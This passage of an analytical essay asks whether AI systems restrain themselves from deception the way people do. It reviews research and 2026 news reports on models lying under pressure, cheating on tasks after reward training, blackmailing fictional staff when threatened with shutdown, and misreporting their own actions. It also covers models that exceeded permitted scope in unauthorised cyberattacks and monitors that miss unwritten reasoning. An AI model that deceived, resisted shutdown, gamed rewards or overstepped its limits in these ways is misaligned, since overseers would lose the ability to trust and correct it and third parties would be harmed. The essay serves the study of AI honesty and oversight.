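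A reader of Soares's post argued roughly that deception is a relation between a system and a person, so a system can treat it as a bad consequence and avoid it with the same planning it uses for everything else. The system would still need a good idea of what counts as misleading someone, and it would have to want to find out, unlike the participants who didn't press the button. Like Carlsmith's honest person, it would also have to refuse to tell one lie to prevent five. The restraint has to cover anything the system itself does to mislead its overseers.

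An experimenter could find out which sort of restraint an agent has by keeping the payoffs and the risk constant and changing only the method of deception. One version could require a false statement, another a true but misleading one, and another only a well-timed silence. If the agent is honest in the first and deceives in the others, its restraint applies to the act of lying rather than to misleading people in general. The experimenter could also give the agent more time to look for methods, which should increase deception only if its restraint doesn't cover some of them. Or the experimenter could offer the agent a free chance to check whether its report will mislead the reader, which an agent that minds misleading people has a reason to take.

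An experiment with 701 members of the German public comes close to this. Spiekermann recounts how Ockenfels and Werner had participants share either €1,000 or €3,000 with a stranger. Someone with €3,000 could give exactly €500 and let the stranger think it was half of the smaller sum, without saying anything untrue. Only 2.6 per cent did this when the stranger would learn the real amount, compared with 7.6 per cent when the stranger wouldn't. So removing the risk of discovery led about one more person in twenty to mislead the stranger. Many of the others may have wanted to give more than €500 anyway, so the result doesn't show how many of them would have minded misleading the stranger.

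## What the behaviour of current AI systems shows

Researchers can give AI systems many of the tests they give people. Language models first learn to predict human writing, so they may have picked up human restraint as well as grammar. Developers then train them to complete tasks, which might weaken that restraint, especially as the models become more capable.

### Restraint by imitation

Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that training an AI system to imitate people is safe. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they had such control. A system that seized power and let everyone die would be a terrible imitation of a person, so training for good imitation strongly discourages that behaviour.

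Cohen and Hutter then answer six arguments to the contrary. One, from a 2008 essay by Yudkowsky, is that a system that predicts people well has to decide what to pay attention to. Those decisions serve the goal of accurate prediction, and almost any goal is easier to reach with control of the world's resources, so the part of the system that directs its attention would try to take over. Cohen and Hutter reply that accurate prediction is a very short-term goal. They also think this part of the system would have no reason to believe it could affect the world, because its past choices have affected only the calculation it belongs to, and the simplest explanation of that history is that its influence ends when the calculation does.

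If Cohen and Hutter are right, an imitator doesn't need a conscience of its own. A good copy of the accountant would leave the money alone because she does, but human writing also includes the work of embezzlers, and a good copy of one would take it. An imitator with a ruler's powers might also behave as rulers have. Their conclusion is only about extinction, and avoiding that is a much lower standard than being honest with an auditor. It also covers only systems that do nothing but imitate, while developers train today's leading models further.

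In his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says that models inherit a vast range of human-like motivations, or "personas", from the text they learn to predict. He thinks later training mostly selects among these personas rather than giving the model a new goal. The argument that capable AI will inevitably seek power or deceive people assumes that a model pursues one narrow goal in a clean, consequentialist way, but he says Anthropic's research has found something much messier.

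On this view, the honesty of an AI accountant depends on which kind of accountant its developers selected. Anthropic tries to select a good one with a "constitution", a document describing the character and values it wants its Claude models to have. Amodei says that training at the level of character carries over surprisingly well to new situations. He has a commercial interest in this being true, but he doesn't treat human-like motivations as safe in themselves. Some people do severe harm because of their brains, experiences or circumstances, and he worries about a much more powerful version of such a person. Models' training data also includes many stories in which AI rebels against humanity.

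Amodei adds that a fault in one AI system could appear in many others at the same time, because AI companies share training methods and may build on a small number of base models. By contrast, an employer who catches one accountant stealing learns little about the next one.

### Training that rewards results

After the imitation stage, developers give a model tasks such as writing software and reward it when the work succeeds. Amodei describes the pessimists' worry that a model that practises enough tasks may learn to seek power in general, because gaining power helps with many of them. It could likewise learn to deceive if false reports sometimes earned higher scores. Byrnes expects this kind of training to wear away the niceness that models get from human text.

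An experiment at Anthropic gives some support to both sides. The developers told Claude not to cheat, then trained it on real production tasks where it could get a high score by cheating. It cheated, and afterwards it also behaved destructively in ways unrelated to the tasks. Amodei suggests that the model had concluded it was a bad person. The developers then asked it to cheat whenever it could, saying this would help them understand the tasks. He reports that this solved the problem.

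Rewarding results taught the model to do something its instructions forbade, as the pessimists expect. But a planner that cared only about its score would have no reason to behave worse elsewhere because somebody had called the cheating wrong. The model's behaviour looks more like that of an employee whose first theft changes how she sees herself. The remedy resembles the excuses on Bandura's list, because it changed only how the act was described. So models may inherit human restraint along with some of the ways people lose it.

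### The same dishonest request, to people and to models

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison between people and AI systems. The researchers asked 390 people to write instructions for an agent that would report die rolls for them, with more money for higher numbers. Another 975 people acted as agents and earned more if they followed the instructions they received. The researchers also gave the instructions to four language models released in 2023 and 2024 (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3).

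When the instructions asked for honest reports, people and models nearly always gave them. When the instructions asked for as much cheating as possible, models complied more often than people. Llama 3.3 complied with 79 per cent of these requests and the other three models with 98 per cent. In a second task, participants earned money and then declared it for a 35 per cent tax that went to the Red Cross. Models complied with about 60 per cent of the requests to declare nothing. Across the two tasks, people complied with only about 25 to 40 per cent of the requests for full cheating, although refusing cost them money.

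Köbis and colleagues explain the gap by saying that people, unlike machines, bear a moral cost when they carry out a dishonest request. This is very close to c, the intrinsic restraint in the deception condition, so the result supports the reply that people have social drives which AI systems may lack. It does not show models deceiving their overseers, because the overseer was the person who wrote the instructions, and the models did what she asked. Similarly, if the accountant's manager told her to understate the company's income, she would be deceiving the tax office but not her manager if she agreed, and refusing would be honest but disobedient. The models also had nothing of their own to gain, so the experiment can't show what they would do if they had.

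A general reminder that dishonesty violates principles of fairness made GPT-4 refuse most of the time. The other three models still usually misreported the die rolls unless the user's instructions ended with an explicit ban on doing so. By contrast, the accountant's employer does not have to forbid false invoices in every email. The researchers suggest that newer models may be harder to correct because their developers have trained them more heavily to please users.

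Delegation also changed what people asked for. In two earlier experiments with 597 and 801 participants, about 95 per cent of those who reported their own die rolls were honest. Among those who handed the job to a simple program, honesty depended on how they gave it instructions:

| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the numbers themselves | about 95% |
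| Wrote a rule for each number | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | about 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

Someone who turns a dial towards profit never has to tell the program to lie. This resembles the experiments in which people avoided learning whom they were hurting by not pressing the button. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, they requested about as much cheating from machines as from people in the dice task, and slightly more from machines in the tax task.

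A company's honesty depends partly on employees who refuse to take part in fraud. In the dice experiment, 55 of the 390 participants asked the machine to cheat fully. People who complied with 40 per cent of those requests would have carried out 22, while models that complied with 98 per cent would have carried out 54. A company that replaced its accountants with AI systems could therefore become much less honest, even if the systems never deceived their managers.

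### Whether more capable models lie more

A model that gets a fact wrong has lied only if it had the right answer. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built a test of more than 1,500 cases to distinguish lies from mistakes. They first ask a model a neutral question several times, sometimes with related questions, and treat the answer it gives consistently as its belief. Then they put the model under pressure, for example by having it write a press statement in which the truth would be inconvenient. If it contradicts its earlier answer, they count that as a lie. Another language model classifies the responses, and its verdicts agreed with human labels in 86.4 per cent of a sample of 150.

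In results that Ren and colleagues published in March 2025, leading models lied in between 26.6 per cent of cases (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63 per cent (Grok 2). Models also often avoided the question or had no consistent belief, so no leading model was plainly honest in more than 46 per cent of cases. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more factually accurate but also to lie more. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlation of training computation with accuracy was 0.87, and its correlation with honesty was −0.60.

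Later results suggest that restraint grows with ability, contrary to what this finding seemed to show. On Scale Labs' *MASK*, a leaderboard that uses 500 unpublished cases, Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning avoided lying in about 95 per cent of cases. *Smarter Models Lie Less*, a forum post, compared the leaderboard's scores with three tests of ability and found correlations of 0.15, 0.47 and 0.52, although the lowest could easily be chance. Anthropic's more recent models have not improved steadily. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives scores of 89.1 per cent for Sonnet 4.6, 90.3 per cent for Opus 4.6 and 95.4 per cent for Mythos Preview.

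Developers' choices seem to affect honesty more than ability does. Gemini 2.5 Pro was about as capable as the Claude models of its time, yet it avoided lying in only about 56 per cent of cases. Ren and colleagues also attribute high scores more to design and later training than to the abilities that models get from imitating text. These findings count against the view that capable models must become liars, but they also mean that we shouldn't expect scale alone to make models honest.

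The high scores somewhat overstate the models' honesty. The leaderboard counts evasive answers and inconsistent beliefs as not lying, and these make up roughly 25 to 35 per cent of responses. A model that scores 95 per cent may therefore be plainly honest only 60 to 70 per cent of the time. Developers may also have trained their models on similar cases, and a capable model might recognise the test. Much of the pressure is a direct request for a false statement, so MASK partly measures obedience, as the dice experiment did.

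The benchmark compares models only with one another. Nobody knows how an accountant would score if her manager asked her to draft the same press statements, and she might not reach 95 per cent. The scores are evidence about intrinsic restraint, because lying in these cases brings no real reward or punishment. They can't show whether that restraint would hold if lying brought a large gain.

### Lies that help and lies that don't

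If the consequentialist deception argument is right, models should lie more when lying is useful. *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025) tested this with a simple game. Each player chooses A or B, and one player wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. The model chose first, in secret, and then wrote its own message to the other player. The instructions did not mention lying. The researchers counted the message as deceptive if it named the option the model had not chosen.

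They played the game 144 times with each of eight models, then changed the conditions. In one version, the other player had already chosen when the message arrived, so a lie could achieve nothing. In another, neither player could win any points. A third included the reminder "Remember that lying is morally wrong". The table shows the number of deceptions in 144 games for four of the models.

| Model | Lie could help | Lie came too late | No points to win | Reminder about lying |
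|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 23 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Opus | 32 | 5 | 4 | 13 |
| Llama 3 70b | 71 | 25 | 32 | 58 |

Five of the eight models lied significantly more often when a lie could influence the other player. A habit of saying false things would not by itself produce this pattern. A few points in a made-up game were enough to motivate the lies, which weakens the claim that AI systems will deceive only if their goals turn out to be very alien. Still, no model lied in more than half of the games, even when a lie could have helped it and nobody would have punished it for lying. Either the models had some restraint or they often failed to see the opportunity, and the results don't show which.

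In their study's summary, Taylor and Bergen report a trade-off between reasoning and honesty, but they call the evidence for it weak. They compared scores on a mathematics test with how much more each model lied when lying was useful, and only one of their three correlations was statistically significant. That correlation was 0.81 across seven models. Without Claude Opus it falls to about 0.62, which could be chance with only six models. The correlation between mathematics scores and total lies in the main game is about 0.54, which could also be chance.

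The other player is a rival, not an overseer, so these lies are closer to bluffing at cards than to falsifying accounts. Earlier researchers found that people bluff in such games too, but Taylor and Bergen tested no people, so their study doesn't show whether the models bluffed more than people would.

### Models in an employee's position

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* tests of 2025 put models in a position closer to the accountant's by giving them a role in a fictional organisation. Amodei recalls that when Claude learned it would be shut down, it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown. Models from the other major developers often did the same.

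No human baseline seems to exist for these tests. Real employees rarely blackmail their managers, but they are also rarely about to lose everything while holding a secret that could save them. A fair comparison would have to make people believe they were in that position, and no ethics committee is likely to allow it. The threat of shutdown makes honest work worth very little, so H is low in the deception condition, and some people would probably behave badly too. Blackmail is also a form of coercion that need not involve deception, so the tests are evidence about whether a system shows restraint when threatened, and only indirectly about whether it would lie to an overseer.

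Critics say that tests like these trap the model by setting up a situation in which bad behaviour is the logical next step. Amodei answers that ordinary training may contain similar traps that developers will recognise only afterwards. That is a good reason to take the tests seriously, but we can't infer from the rate of blackmail in a staged crisis how often a model would blackmail someone in ordinary work.

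Staged tests can also make models look better than they are. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognise during some evaluations that it was being tested. When the company altered a test model's internals so that it treated the situation as real, it behaved worse.

### False reports and unauthorised actions in 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it was permitted to do without checking first.

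Exceeding instructions and making false reports are different faults. An accountant who pays a supplier early without asking has exceeded her instructions, but she deceives her employer only if she then hides the payment. The false reports are more relevant here because overseers read them. But the press accounts give no figure for how often these reports occurred, and no explanation of how OpenAI distinguished deceptive reports from mistaken ones.

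The model had also become better at finishing difficult work. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI had reduced "model laziness", where a model stops before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it was hard to make a model push through obstacles and also stay within its permitted scope. This is roughly what we would expect if rewarding results weakens restraint, but OpenAI had not yet found the cause. OpenAI plans to keep the same base model and use further training to reward the correct behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. If that works, the problem was what the developers rewarded rather than the model's ability.

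The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity work. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra completed an unauthorised attack on simulated software suppliers in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5 in a smaller set of tests. Astra sometimes invented identities to deceive the simulated developers. In some runs it continued after being told that anything not on a list was out of bounds.

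The increase is striking, but completed attacks depend on skill as well as willingness. Suppose two models each attempt an attack in 30 per cent of runs. If one succeeds almost every time and the other about a fifth of the time, they will complete attacks in roughly 29 and 6 per cent of runs, even though they are equally restrained. To tell whether restraint had weakened, we would need to know how often each model tried.

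Astra's written reasoning is more informative on that point. According to Eastern Eye, the model sometimes concluded that an action was outside its permitted scope and went ahead anyway, because it considered the action harmless or because nobody had explicitly forbidden it. An accountant whose restraint covers only false figures might reason similarly about a well-timed audit. So greater ability may have given the model more chances to act on a weakness it already had. AISI noted that OpenAI's usual safeguards were off and that the model may have suspected it was in a simulation. If it did, it might have been right to call the attack harmless, but it was still disobeying its instructions.

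Some incidents went beyond staged tests and affected real systems. The July incident at Hugging Face involved more than 1,000 OpenAI agents, according to Eastern Eye, although not all of them joined the attack. Engadget reports that OpenAI's agents also targeted websites of two US government departments or agencies and broke into Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI found more than 50 cases in which agents had posted users' images on photo-sharing sites. These events are better evidence than simulations are that models will act without permission when the consequences are real. However, the accounts mostly describe unauthorised access and contain little about whether the agents lied to their overseers about it. At least some of the incidents also happened during training or testing rather than in ordinary work for customers.

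One incident shows how much power overseers still have. On 20 September, an OpenAI research model in training reached a public chatbot, although it was supposed to work offline. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* says that a monitoring system detected this after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. The typical workplace fraud in the examiners' records lasted 12 months before anyone noticed. Current AI systems may therefore often have a lower p in the deception condition than the accountant does, which supports the reply that power matters. But news reports, like the fraud records, include only what someone detected.

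### Better behaviour with higher stakes

Developers publish the results of their own safety tests in documents called system cards. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of part of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic considered the model its best aligned so far by a significant margin, but also probably its greatest alignment risk. Anthropic explained that a more capable model can do more harm on the rarer occasions when it misbehaves.

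Suppose an older model misbehaves in one task in 1,000 and does $100 of damage each time. A newer one misbehaves in one task in 10,000 but does $5,000 of damage each time. Although the newer model misbehaves less often, its expected damage per task is higher, at 50 cents compared with 10 cents for the older one.

Anthropic's later system cards show no steady trend. Mythos 5 did about as well as Opus 4.8 on alignment tests and slightly worse than Mythos Preview, according to *Claude Fable 5*, a copy of the card for Mythos 5 and a related model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates its alignment risk as very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports no new concerning alignment properties. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes that model's card as saying that the risk is very low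 but higher than before Mythos Preview. He reads the sequence as a sign that abilities are improving faster than techniques for keeping models aligned.

These are a company's judgements of its own products. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a forum review, praises the card for admitting its limits but thinks some of its verdicts are too confident. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning miss any reasoning it doesn't write down. The review also argues that Anthropic underestimates how often the model recognises a test. It adds that the models that help judge the results come largely from the same family, so they may share the model's blind spots.

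Even perfect tests could fail to reveal rare lapses. A model that got through 3,000 independent tests without a lapse could still have one in about every 1,000 tasks. At that rate, an accountant might go years without doing anything wrong, but a model that handled a million tasks a day would misbehave about 1,000 times a day. And if the model's restraint depended on the size of the temptation, 3,000 tests with small temptations would not show how it would respond to a large one.
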